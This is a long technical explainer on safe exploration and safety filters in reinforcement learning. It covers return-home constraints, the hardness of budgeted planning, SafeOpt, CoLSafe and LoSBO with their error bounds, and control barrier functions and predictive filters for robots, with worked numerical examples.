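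On the slope, the penalty comes to −2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.18 per attempt. Reaching home counts as 1, so the calculated chance of return v satisfies

v = −0.18 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × v,

which gives v = 0.8. The averaged model gave 1 and the truth is 0.9. The corrected model errs on the safe side by doubling the chance of failure, from 0.1 to 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel noticed the same factor of two in their experiments on small grids, where the penalty was twice as large as it needed to be.

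With this correction, the problem separates into two parts. The computer first finds the best way home from every state, which is an ordinary planning problem and gives v(s) for each state. It then plans the exploration, maximizing the usual reward plus a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, subject to

E[Σ γᵗ((1 − γ)v(sₜ) + γσ(sₜ, aₜ))] ≥ δ.

The factor 1 − γ is the probability that the recall comes at any given step. In the Mars experiment γ was 0.999, so the rover could expect a recall after about 1,000 steps. The constraint now limits an expected total, as in a CMDP, so linear programming can solve the problem efficiently. The separation is possible because the exploration plan depends on the way home only through v.

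The calculation is conservative. If the operators require a return probability of 0.85, the slope meets the requirement, but the planner rules it out because the calculated probability is only 0.8. The planner therefore searches a smaller set of policies and may miss the best safe one. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that existing exploration methods did not look for the best plan either, because optimal exploration is NP-hard even without a safety constraint. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) proves that finding a near-optimal policy can also be NP-hard in another setting without a safety constraint.

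### What the rover paid for safety

The Mars simulation used a 50 by 100 grid and ran for 15,000 steps, with a new plan after each step. The table shows the average planning time and the reduction in entropy, which measures how much the rover learned.

| Required probability of return | Planning time per step | Compared with no constraint | Reduction in entropy | Compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
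| No constraint | 1.62 s | 1 | 3,214 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 5.86 s | 3.6 | 7,680 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 10.94 s | 6.8 | 12,660 | 3.9 |
| 0.70 | 4.57 s | 2.8 | 35,975 | 11.2 |

The ratios between planning times are more informative than the times in seconds, which date from 2012 and are only of historical interest. Safety made planning about three to seven times slower, a modest slowdown for approximating an NP-hard problem. The differences between the three safety levels are less informative, because planning times varied widely from step to step (at the 0.90 level, the spread was 7.14 seconds around the average).

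All three safe explorers learned more than the unrestricted one in the same number of steps. The unrestricted rover was stuck in a crater, so a faster computer would not have helped it. This was a single map, but Moldovan and Abbeel also tested random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, some with walls, and the safety constraint again increased the share of the map the explorer uncovered.

### Packing a budget

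McMahan and Zhu proved that planning under a budget that may never be exceeded is NP-hard. They related it to the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. For example, a robot might choose at each step whether to take a measurement, where each measurement has a scientific value and uses some of the battery. The best policy selects the most valuable set of measurements that the battery can support, so a fast planner would also solve the knapsack problem quickly. Planning is therefore hard even with one state, two actions and no uncertainty.

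A limit on average cost avoids the difficulty because the policy can randomize. The warehouse robot in the earlier example averaged two and a half shortcuts per trial, and linear programming can efficiently find policies that randomize in this way. But a robot cannot take half a measurement in a single run, and averaging across runs does not help when every run must stay within budget. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that the average-cost problem also becomes NP-hard if designers forbid random choices, as they might to keep a car from changing lanes at random.

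With two or more budgets, even an approximate answer, which would often be good enough, can be intractable to compute. For example, if the robot must stay within its battery capacity and also bring back measurements of at least a certain total value, finding any policy that does both is as hard as the knapsack problem. McMahan and Zhu prove that with two budgets, finding any policy that meets the constraints is NP-hard, however low its reward is allowed to be. For a single budget, McMahan gives a polynomial-time method that strictly respects the budget and comes as close to the best reward as the user wants. The method does not extend to several budgets or to a limit on the probability of overspending, and in those cases there is provably no efficient approximation unless P = NP.

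McMahan and Zhu also identify conditions under which planning is fast. Their exact method tracks the cost so far, so its running time grows with the number of different totals that can occur. If a car has a 60-liter tank and the planner counts fuel in whole liters, there are at most 61 totals. If there are 15 optional measurements that each use an arbitrary amount of battery, there can be 2¹⁵ totals, or about 33,000. In their test with 15 steps and arbitrary costs, the exact method already took about a minute. They note that the method technically runs in polynomial time on any real machine, because computers store numbers with fixed precision, but they concede that it can still require far too much computation.

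Planning also becomes fast if the operators tolerate slight overspending. The planner rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, so many different totals become equal. With 100 steps and a unit of one hundredth of the tolerance, the total rounding error cannot exceed the tolerance. The method requires that no single cost be enormously larger than the budget. With a tolerance of 10%, it planned 100 steps in about two seconds. If overspending is unacceptable, the operators can give the planner a slightly smaller budget, so that any overspending stays within the real budget. The smaller budget can in principle greatly reduce the reward, but the loss was small in tests, even in the worst trial.

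The planner can do all this before the robot moves. While working, the robot only has to keep a running total and look up the next action in a table. McMahan and Zhu leave open how a robot could stay within the budget while learning such a policy.

### Hard in theory and fast in practice

An NP-hardness proof is about the hardest cases of a problem as the problem grows. It gives designers reason not to expect a method that solves every case quickly and exactly. It does not give the running time for a particular controller with a fixed number of joints. McMahan and Zhu suggest that their worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic.

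The difficulty of checking a policy can depend on exactly how the requirement is worded. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) show that when the uncertainty about each action is independent of the others, it is easy to verify whether a policy always achieves a fixed level of performance. But if the policy must come within a fixed distance of the best possible result in each model, finding a model that breaks the requirement is NP-hard, because the policy's performance and the best possible result both change with the model. Song and Marrero applied this second kind of requirement to the treatment of high blood pressure, using conservative bounds. Of about 32 million American adults with more than one admissible treatment, they could certify a choice of treatments for 93.6%. When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, their construction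 met the limit for only 0.2%, much as the rover failed when it planned on an averaged map.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves, again using 3SAT, that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy satisfies several safety constraints under the worst possible behavior of the environment, even though a computer can evaluate each policy efficiently. The paper also refutes earlier claims, including some in Kitamura's previous work, that a standard gradient method solves such problems efficiently. In a counterexample with only two possible environments, the method stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, while another policy has a cost of 0.1. A learning robot would face this difficulty mainly when updating its policy, which it can do between trials.

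A polynomial bound can be misleading too, because the number of states may be enormous. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) presents an exploration method whose computation grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. However, the boundary of the safe set, which the method has to explore, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six velocities, so a grid with ten values for each contains 10¹² states.

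*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of theory and practice. It studies how to decide whether some policy can avoid failure forever from a given state, assuming the system's behavior is fully known. One algorithm works backwards from the failure states and takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, the best guarantee of any in the paper. In tests, it ran out of memory because there were too many failure states to list. An older algorithm, TarjanSafe, can take exponential time, but it was fast on most of the test problems because it usually had to examine only a small fraction of the states. Its running time did grow exponentially on a task modeled on the video game Flappy Bird. Schmalz and Jain designed a third algorithm that matches TarjanSafe on the easy problems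 and avoids its exponential growth on the game. It decided almost all cases within a second, including some with 80 variables and well over 10¹⁴⁰ conceivable states.

A check that takes one second can run between trials, but on a machine with a 10-millisecond control period it takes 100 periods. The new algorithm's worst-case time bound doesn't help within a control period either, because it grows with the number of states, and with 10¹⁴⁰ states it is too large to use as a deadline.

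## Safety guarantees learned from measurements, and how their cost grows

The algorithms that Schmalz and Jain compared decide whether a state is safe when the system's behavior is fully known. When a rover explores unfamiliar ground, the steepness of the next square is unknown, and an engineer tuning a robot arm does not know which settings will make it hit something. The learner has to infer safety from noisy measurements, which it may take only where safety is already established. One family of methods starts from a few states or settings known to be safe, called a safe seed, and enlarges the safe set a little after each measurement. In the usual version, every new measurement makes the next calculation slower.

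### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats a whole trial as one measurement. Suppose an engineer is tuning a gain, a number that sets how strongly a robot arm corrects its errors. The computer proposes a gain, the arm performs its task, and the sensors record how well it did and how close it came to an obstacle. The original version puts the safety threshold on the performance score itself, while later versions measure safety separately. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method needs a threshold h, a safe seed and a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how fast the safety value can change as the setting changes.

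After each trial, the computer updates a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that predicts the unknown safety function and states how uncertain each prediction is. For every candidate setting x, it forms a confidence interval

μ(x) ± βσ(x),

where μ(x) is the prediction, σ(x) is the model's standard deviation and β is a factor meant to make the interval wide enough to contain the true value with high probability. The computer keeps only the part of the interval that agrees with all earlier ones, so the lower end l(x) can only rise and the upper end u(x) can only fall.

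The Lipschitz constant then extends what the computer knows about one setting to its neighbors. The computer certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x that it has already certified satisfies

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two. Suppose that the arm must stay at least 2 cm from the obstacle and that its clearance changes by at most 3 cm per unit of gain. If the model is confident that the clearance at a gain of 5 is at least 5 cm, every gain between 4 and 6 leaves at least 2 cm, and the computer can certify that whole range without another trial.

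To choose the next trial, the computer looks for certified settings that might beat the best one found so far and for "expanders", certified settings where a favorable result would let it certify new ones. It picks the candidate with the widest confidence interval, because a trial there is the most informative. The arm runs again, and the cycle repeats.

### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other because the arm returns to its starting position between trials. A rover has to drive to the place it wants to measure. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted the method to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP, which adds two conditions to the threshold test. A new state must be reachable in one step from the current safe set, and it must have returnability,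 meaning that the rover can get back from it. For a set of states S and a target set H, they define

R_reach(S) = S together with every state that one action reaches from S,

R_ret(S, H) = H together with every state in S from which one action leads into H.

At each update, S is the set of states that pass the threshold test and H is the previous safe set. Each application of R_ret adds states that are one step further from H, and the computer repeats it until nothing more is added. The result contains every state from which the rover can get back to H by some path through S. A gentle ledge inside a crater may pass the threshold test and be easy to reach, but if every way out is too steep, it fails the returnability test and the rover stays away.

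Moldovan and Abbeel's return-home problem is NP-hard. This version needs only an ordinary search on a map, because Turchetta and colleagues assume that where each action leads is known and only its safety is uncertain. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never violates the threshold and eventually finds every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen measurement accuracy.

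The test of SafeMDP used elevation data for a 120 by 70 meter area of Mars, with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that was safely reachable. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and a version without the threshold test drove over the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe action. When the rover went to the most uncertain safe place, ignoring expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

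The experiment, however, used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. In the proof, the factor β grows with the number of measurements and includes the constant 300. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, explaining that a guarantee covering all steps together makes the rover very cautious. At the 525th measurement, with δ at 0.05, the proven formula would make the intervals hundreds of times as wide, and the rover could probably have certified little beyond its seed.

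A later algorithm, SNO-MDP by Akifumi Wachi and Yanan Sui (2020), also pursues a reward. It first enlarges the safe set in much the same way, then looks for the best policy within it. The resulting policy is provably close to the best safe policy. In a variant with early stopping, the rover ends the first phase once the best policy it can foresee leads into the interior of the safe set, because mapping the rest of the boundary would then help little.

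### Why the check slows down as the agent learns

To predict the safety value at a state s, a GP compares s with every measurement so far:

μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

Here y is the list of n measurements, k(s) lists how similar s is to each measured state, K is an n by n table of the similarities between the measured states, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The slowest step is inverting the table, which takes on the order of n³ operations, so the calculation slows down as the agent collects more measurements. The inversion takes about a million operations with 100 measurements and about 512 million with 800.

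*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) states that efficient implementations can reduce this growth to about n², so eight times the data means 64 times the work. Reducing it further requires approximating the GP, and the theoretical guarantees are then lost, according to the same paper. SafeOpt's proof assumes the exact GP, so an approximation would need its own error bound before anyone could rely on it for safety.

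How much this matters depends on what counts as a measurement. If each measurement is a whole trial, n may never exceed a few hundred. But a robot that records a safety value with each of its 100 commands a second has 60,000 measurements after ten minutes. A single inversion would take on the order of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, which no onboard computer could finish within the 10-millisecond control period.

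### A local average in place of the Gaussian process

*A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk et al., 2023) introduced CoLSafe, which keeps the structure of SafeOpt but replaces the GP with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a statistical method from 1964. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) extended CoLSafe to sequential problems as CoLSafe-MDP, which keeps SNO-MDP's two phases and its reachability and returnability conditions.

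The estimator is a weighted average of nearby measurements:

ĝ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / κ(s), with κ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ).

The weight K(s, sᵢ) depends on the distance between s and sᵢ, the place where measurement i was taken, and is zero beyond a distance λ, the bandwidth. The simplest kernel, the box kernel, gives every measurement within λ a weight of 1, so the estimate is the plain average of those measurements and κ(s) is their number.

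This average can be wrong for two reasons. The measurements come from places up to λ away, where the true value may differ by as much as Lλ. More data does not remove this error, because all the neighbors may differ in the same direction. The measurements are also noisy, but this error shrinks as their number grows. Murali and colleagues prove that the total error is at most

e(s) = Lλ + (σ / κ(s)) · √(2 ln((2|S| / δ) · √(1 + ν(s)))) · √(1 + ν(s)),

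where σ describes the size of the noise, |S| is the number of states and ν(s) is the sum of the squared weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every state at every time, for the reward as well as the safety value. If there are no measurements nearby, the bound is infinite.

For their synthetic test on a 20 by 20 grid, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, with a box kernel. For a state with 10 measurements nearby, κ and ν are both 10, and the noise term is

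(0.04 / 10) · √(2 ln(16,000 · √11)) · √11 ≈ 0.062.

Adding Lλ = 0.08 gives an error bound of about 0.142. The table shows how the bound changes with more data.

| Measurements within λ | Noise term | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.086 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.080 |

The bound never falls below 0.08, however long the agent measures. A smaller λ would lower this floor, but fewer measurements would then count towards each average.

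The floor makes the method cautious. In their Mars test, Murali and colleagues define the safety value as minus the tangent of the slope and treat slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe, so the threshold is −0.554. To certify a neighboring cell at distance 1, the rover has to subtract the error bound and 0.08 for the distance. After 10 measurements, it can certify the cell only if the average slope where it stands is below about 18 degrees. Even with unlimited data, that limit rises only to about 21.5 degrees.

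### The constant-time update

Calculated from scratch, the average takes longer as measurements accumulate, though the time grows only in proportion to their number. Murali and colleagues avoid even this growth. Because they work with a finite list of states, they know in advance every place where they will need an estimate, and they store three running totals for each one:

θ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ, κ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ), ν(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ)².

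When a new measurement arrives, the computer adds its contribution only to the totals of states within λ of where it was taken. The new estimate is θ(s) / κ(s), and the error bound follows from κ(s) and ν(s). On a grid with unit spacing and λ = 1, each measurement changes the totals of five cells, the measured cell and its four neighbors. The time needed to process a measurement does not grow with the number of earlier measurements.

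Updating the estimate takes constant time, but the algorithm also has to recompute the safe set and the return paths, which takes longer on a larger map. The table of totals can also become very large. Storing three totals for each of the 10¹² grid states of the six-jointed arm in the previous section would take about 24 terabytes. The method suits a two-dimensional map much better than a body with many joints, and Murali and colleagues name higher-dimensional problems as future work.

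The estimate that takes less computation also needs more data. Murali and colleagues prove that exploration ends after at most D · |S| · N moves, where N is the number of nearby measurements needed to reach the chosen accuracy and D is the longest of the shortest paths between two safe states. On the 20 by 20 grid, an accuracy of 0.10 requires about 100 measurements per state, and D can be 38, so the limit is about 1.5 million moves. In practice, exploration finishes sooner because each measurement also counts toward the neighboring states. The guarantee for the final policy is also loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the largest possible total reward is 100, and the policy's total may fall short of the best safe total by up to 2 × 0.10 / 0.01 = 20.

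### An hour against twelve seconds

Baumann and colleagues compared CoLSafe with SafeOpt on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The algorithms tuned two controller parameters over 410 trials. Before the last trial, SafeOpt took about an hour on a standard laptop to update the safe set and propose the next setting, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. The 2023 paper had reported nearly the same times for the same arm, more than an hour compared with 12.5 seconds.

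CoLSafe's safe set grew faster at first but had stopped growing by the 60th trial, while SafeOpt's kept growing and ended up larger. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend SafeOpt when computing power is plentiful, the problem is small and finding the best setting anywhere in the safe region is important. They also caution that exploration speed depends on the chosen kernels and parameters and is hard to generalize.

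They then ran both algorithms on a real arm. The manufacturer's controller served as the safe seed, and the algorithms could scale each of three stiffness gains to between 0 and 1.2 times its standard value. After every five trials, the arm ran one more with the algorithm's current estimate of the best setting. CoLSafe improved the reward faster than SafeOpt and caused no failures. These trials are better evidence of safety than the simulation because they involved a real arm and obstacle, but they covered only one task.

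Inverting the table probably accounts for less of the hour than the comparison suggests. With 410 measurements, n³ is about 69 million operations, which a laptop completes in well under a second. SafeOpt also has to search for expanders by working out how a result at each safe setting would affect each setting not yet certified. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, found that this search takes up much of the computing time. When tuning six gains of an electric motor, they kept the GP but searched for expanders only along the boundary of the safe set, which reduced the time per trial from about 48 seconds to 28. This shortcut is exact only under a geometric condition and is otherwise a rule of thumb. Some of SafeOpt's slowness may therefore be avoidable without giving up the GP.

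In five runs of 100 trials each on the motor, Wang and colleagues' method violated a threshold 39 times, mostly because the motor responded too slowly or overshot. They observed no damaging behavior under the constraint that protects the hardware from excessive current. They advise against using such a method as the only protection for a drone, which a single bad controller can crash.

All these tuning calculations run between trials, so a slow one only delays the next trial, but the delays can add up. If SafeOpt's calculation time grew with the cube of the number of trials and reached an hour on the last one, the calculations for the whole run would take about 100 hours. CoLSafe's calculations, at no more than 12.3 seconds per trial, would take less than an hour and a half in total. An engineer who has booked the robot for a week might stop SafeOpt before it reached its larger safe set.

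### The Mars comparison

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with the early-stopping version of SNO-MDP. On the synthetic grid, neither algorithm violated the constraint, and both found policies with similar rewards. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations to enlarge the safe set but took less time, because its running time stayed almost flat between 50 and 300 iterations while SNO-MDP's rose steeply.

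The second test used elevation data from Mars on a 40 by 40 grid, with one-sixth of the cells too steep.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for pursuing the reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Violations during exploration | 0 | 1 |
| Certified safe states, as published | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

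The published figure of 1,979 certified safe states cannot be right, because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells. If one-sixth of them are unsafe, only about 1,333 are safe. The paper's claim that CoLSafe-MDP finds nearly three times as many safe states as the baseline depends on this figure. If the baseline's figure of 674 is correct, the true ratio is at most about two. The baseline was also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because early stopping is designed to end the expansion before the safe set is complete.

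The difference in violations is also weak evidence, because it is a difference of only one and the paper gives no figures for repeated runs. Murali and colleagues also had to depart from the published settings for SNO-MDP to reproduce its results, and the settings they chose included the width of its confidence intervals. CoLSafe-MDP ran with the Lipschitz constant from the synthetic grid, so its guarantee applies to the Mars data only if the tangent of the slope changes by no more than 0.08 from one cell to the next.

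The running times support the claim about computation better, since they match the theory's predictions. Exploration was about 14 times faster. The two phases together were only 2.4 times faster, because planning for the reward took most of the time and the faster estimator speeds up only part of that planning.

Murali and colleagues motivate their method with a rover that has little computing power and must decide in real time. But the baseline finished its entire exploration in 10.73 seconds, and a Mars rover moves so slowly that this computation would hardly delay it, even on a much slower processor. The constant-time update would matter far more on a machine that takes a new safety measurement in every control period and cannot pause to compute. None of these experiments involved such a machine.

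The evidence for CoLSafe also comes from a small group of researchers. Dominik Baumann is an author of all three papers on it, and each compares the method with a baseline that CoLSafe's proposers ran themselves. The difference in scaling is a mathematical fact, but the sizes of the safe sets, the rewards and the violations depend on how carefully the baseline was tuned.

### What the learner has to know in advance

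Every guarantee in this family depends on the safety function being smooth to a known degree. If safety could change abruptly from one state to the next, measuring it at one state would give no information about neighboring states. Researchers disagree about which kind of smoothness an engineer can realistically know.

SafeOpt's proof requires a Lipschitz constant and also an upper limit B on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm measures how large and how irregular the function is, according to the GP's similarity measure. A larger B increases the factor β, which widens the confidence intervals. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to obtain B in practice. An engineer may know that a robot's clearance changes by at most 3 cm per unit of gain, but has no comparable experience for estimating a Hilbert space norm. Fiedler and colleagues report that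 all the implementations they know of set β by rule of thumb instead, often to 2 or 3, which invalidates the proof.

They measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function.

| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
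| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

SafeOpt was safe when given the correct norm, but it was often too cautious to start exploring. Overestimating the norm usually leaves the algorithm doing nothing, while underestimating it leads to constraint violations. In the runs with B = 2.5, the permitted failure probability was 1%. The average failure rate was within this limit, but on the worst function more than one run in eight violated the constraint.

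The last row is Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It certifies a new setting x′ from the latest measurement y, taken at setting x, if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If E and L are correct, every certified setting is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The GP still chooses which certified setting to try next, but a bad prediction can only make the search less efficient. This also separates the expensive calculation from the safety check, which now needs only a few subtractions per candidate. If the GP is late, the system could try any certified setting without giving up the guarantee.

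LoSBO has no proof that it explores the whole safe region. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues also gave it a valid Lipschitz constant L, which they calculated from the true function and increased by 10%. They tested the effect of a wrong norm but not of a wrong L. If L is too small, the certification rule can certify an unsafe state. For example, if the algorithm uses L = 0.08 and a state is known to be at least 0.10 above the threshold, the rule certifies a neighbor at distance 1. If the true constant is 0.16, that neighbor may be 0.06 below the threshold.

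Guessing too high can also stop the algorithm from learning. In the Mars test with λ = 1, a constant of 0.28 would have made the error bound and the allowance for distance add up to at least 0.56. Perfectly flat ground is only 0.554 from the threshold, so CoLSafe-MDP could not have certified any new cell from the rover's measurements.

CoLSafe and CoLSafe-MDP also rely on a known Lipschitz constant. Baumann and colleagues consider the constant more intuitive than the norm and note that it can be approximated from data. Fiedler and colleagues object that an estimate from data comes too late when no violation is acceptable, because the trials that supply the data must already be safe.

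*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) takes the other side, although Baumann is a co-author. It argues that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and that the noise limit in LoSBO is unknown too. Its method is to estimate the norm during learning. After each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, ranks them by norm and sets B to a norm near the top of the ranking. In a test with 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two, while the guarantee permits about one in ten.

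The algorithm tuned policies in six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander in wind, without a safety violation. SafeOpt often broke the constraint when its guess for the norm was low, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the guess was high. On a real inverted pendulum, the algorithm improved the controller over 30 trials, all of them safe.

The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to nature's distribution and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. Instead of guessing a number, the engineer has to trust a procedure for generating functions. This procedure also adds computation because the algorithm repeats it after every trial, both for the whole range of settings and for smaller regions around each setting already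 tried.

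## Filters that check every action, and how long they take

The robot arm stands still while SafeOpt or CoLSafe computes the next trial. A legged robot that is learning to walk cannot wait, because it needs a decision on every command before the control period ends. Engineers usually use a safety filter for this, a component between the learner and the motors that checks each proposed action and changes it if it would lead out of the safe set. The learner can then propose any action, because the motors carry out only the filter's output.

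A filter needs a model of how the machine responds to commands. The model can be rough as long as the engineers know how wrong it may be, and they often do. For example, they can measure a car's braking power long before a learner has found the fastest way around a bend. If the learner refines the model with a Gaussian process while it runs, those updates take additional computing time. Four kinds of filter are common, and they differ mainly in how much of the calculation the computer finishes before the machine moves.

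| Filter | Work done beforehand | Work in every control period | Main source of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A table of permitted actions for every state | Look up the current state | The number of states |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The largest possible safe set, on a grid | Read a value from the grid | The number of state variables |
| Control barrier function (CBF) | A formula for the safety margin | Solve a small optimization problem | Finding a valid formula, and the number of constraints |
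| Predictive filter | A small set of states known to be safe | Plan a route to that set | The length of the route |

### Answers stored in advance

To build a shield, the designers divide the machine's possible situations into a finite list of states and mark the harmful ones. For every other state, the computer crosses out each action that could lead to a marked state. If a state has no actions left, the computer marks it too, because the machine would have no safe way out. It repeats this process until nothing changes, and the remaining actions are permitted. Any sequence of them keeps the machine out of harm indefinitely, provided that the model lists every possible outcome. The shield gives no protection if a real robot can skid into a square that the model rules out.

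A table lookup takes a negligible part of even a 1-millisecond control period, but the table can become enormous. With eight possible actions and one bit for each, a table covering a million states fits into a megabyte. The six-jointed arm from the earlier examples has 10¹² grid states, so its table would need a terabyte.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies the same idea to continuous motion. It treats control as a contest in which the controller tries to keep the machine safe while a disturbance, such as wind or an error in the model, pushes it towards harm as hard as the assumed limits allow. For each state x on a grid, the computer works out

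V(x) = min over policies, max over disturbances, of the largest constraint violation at any later time.

If V(x) is zero or less, some policy keeps the machine safe whatever the disturbance. The states with this property form the largest safe set that any filter could use, so reachability restricts exploration less than any other method with the same assumptions. For the earlier car, which brakes at 8 meters per second squared and has to stop 2 meters short of a wall, the set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least 2 + v²/16 meters. That distance is 27 meters at 20 meters a second and about 8 meters at 10 meters a second.

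Most machines have no such formula, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A drone has twelve (its position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation), so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10²⁴ points. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit below six state variables, and *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) puts it below five.

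Another drawback of stored answers is that the table doesn't change as the learner collects data. The data improves the model and might justify a larger safe set, but somebody has to run the long calculation again to compute it.

### A barrier function worked by hand

A CBF filter replaces the grid with a formula. The function h(x) is zero or more where the system is safe, and it measures the remaining margin. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

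rate of change of h ≥ −α · h.

The filter lets a large margin shrink quickly but does not let a margin of zero shrink at all, so a system that starts with h above zero never falls below it. The constant α sets how early the filter intervenes.

Suppose that a wheeled robot must stay at least 2 meters from a person who is standing still. The person is at the origin and the robot is at (3, 0), 3 meters to the east. A suitable function is the squared distance minus the squared limit,

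h = x₁² + x₂² − 4 = 9 − 4 = 5.

The learner proposes the velocity k = (−2, 1), which is 2 meters a second towards the person and 1 meter a second to the north. On a straight line, this would bring the robot within about 1.3 meters of the person. The gradient of h is (2x₁, 2x₂) = (6, 0), so h changes at a rate of 6u₁ if the robot moves with velocity u = (u₁, u₂). With α at 1 per second, the condition becomes

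6u₁ ≥ −5, or u₁ ≥ −0.83.

The proposed value of −2 fails. The filter now has to find the closest velocity that passes:

minimize (u₁ + 2)² + (u₂ − 1)² subject to 6u₁ ≥ −5.

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Its solution is u = (−0.83, 1), so the robot approaches the person more slowly but keeps its full sideways speed. Ten milliseconds later, h has fallen to 4.95 and the filter solves the problem again with a slightly stricter limit. If α were 5, the condition would be 6u₁ ≥ −25, and the filter would leave the learner's command unchanged for now and correct it more sharply later.

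With a single constraint, the computer does not need a solver, because the answer has a formula:

u = k + ∇h · max(0, −αh − ∇h·k) / |∇h|².

In the example, the fraction is (−5 + 12)/36, or about 0.194, and multiplying it by the gradient adds 1.17 to the first component. With many constraints, nobody knows beforehand which will matter, so the computer usually has to solve the QP numerically. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, simulated three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles. Their filter has 54 constraints to prevent collisions and 18 to limit the control inputs.

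The example is easy because it assumes the robot can change its velocity instantly. The braking car cannot, so a valid function has to subtract the braking distance. The result is h = 10 − 2 − 25 = −17 at 10 meters from the wall and 20 meters a second. Finding a valid function is the hard part for a machine with many joints and limited motors, as Knoedler and colleagues point out. If the engineers get it wrong, the QP may have no solution when the machine needs one to stay safe.

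The proof also assumes that the command changes continuously with the state, but a digital controller holds each command for a whole control period. Mestres and colleagues note that the system can break the constraint during that period unless engineers tighten the condition to allow for this.

### Planning a way to safety at every step

A predictive filter does not need a formula for the whole safe set. The engineers only have to identify a small set in which the machine can certainly stay safe, such as all states in which a car is standing still away from obstacles. At every step, the filter looks for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that

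- starts from the current state and follows the model,
- keeps every predicted state and action within its limits,
- ends in the known safe set after N steps,
- and has a first action u₀ as close as possible to the learner's proposal.

The machine carries out only u₀, and the filter then plans again from the new state. If the model is accurate, the filter always has a valid plan to fall back on, because the rest of the old plan still leads to the safe set. This property is called recursive feasibility. It allows the filter to let the learner try almost any action from which the car could still stop in time.

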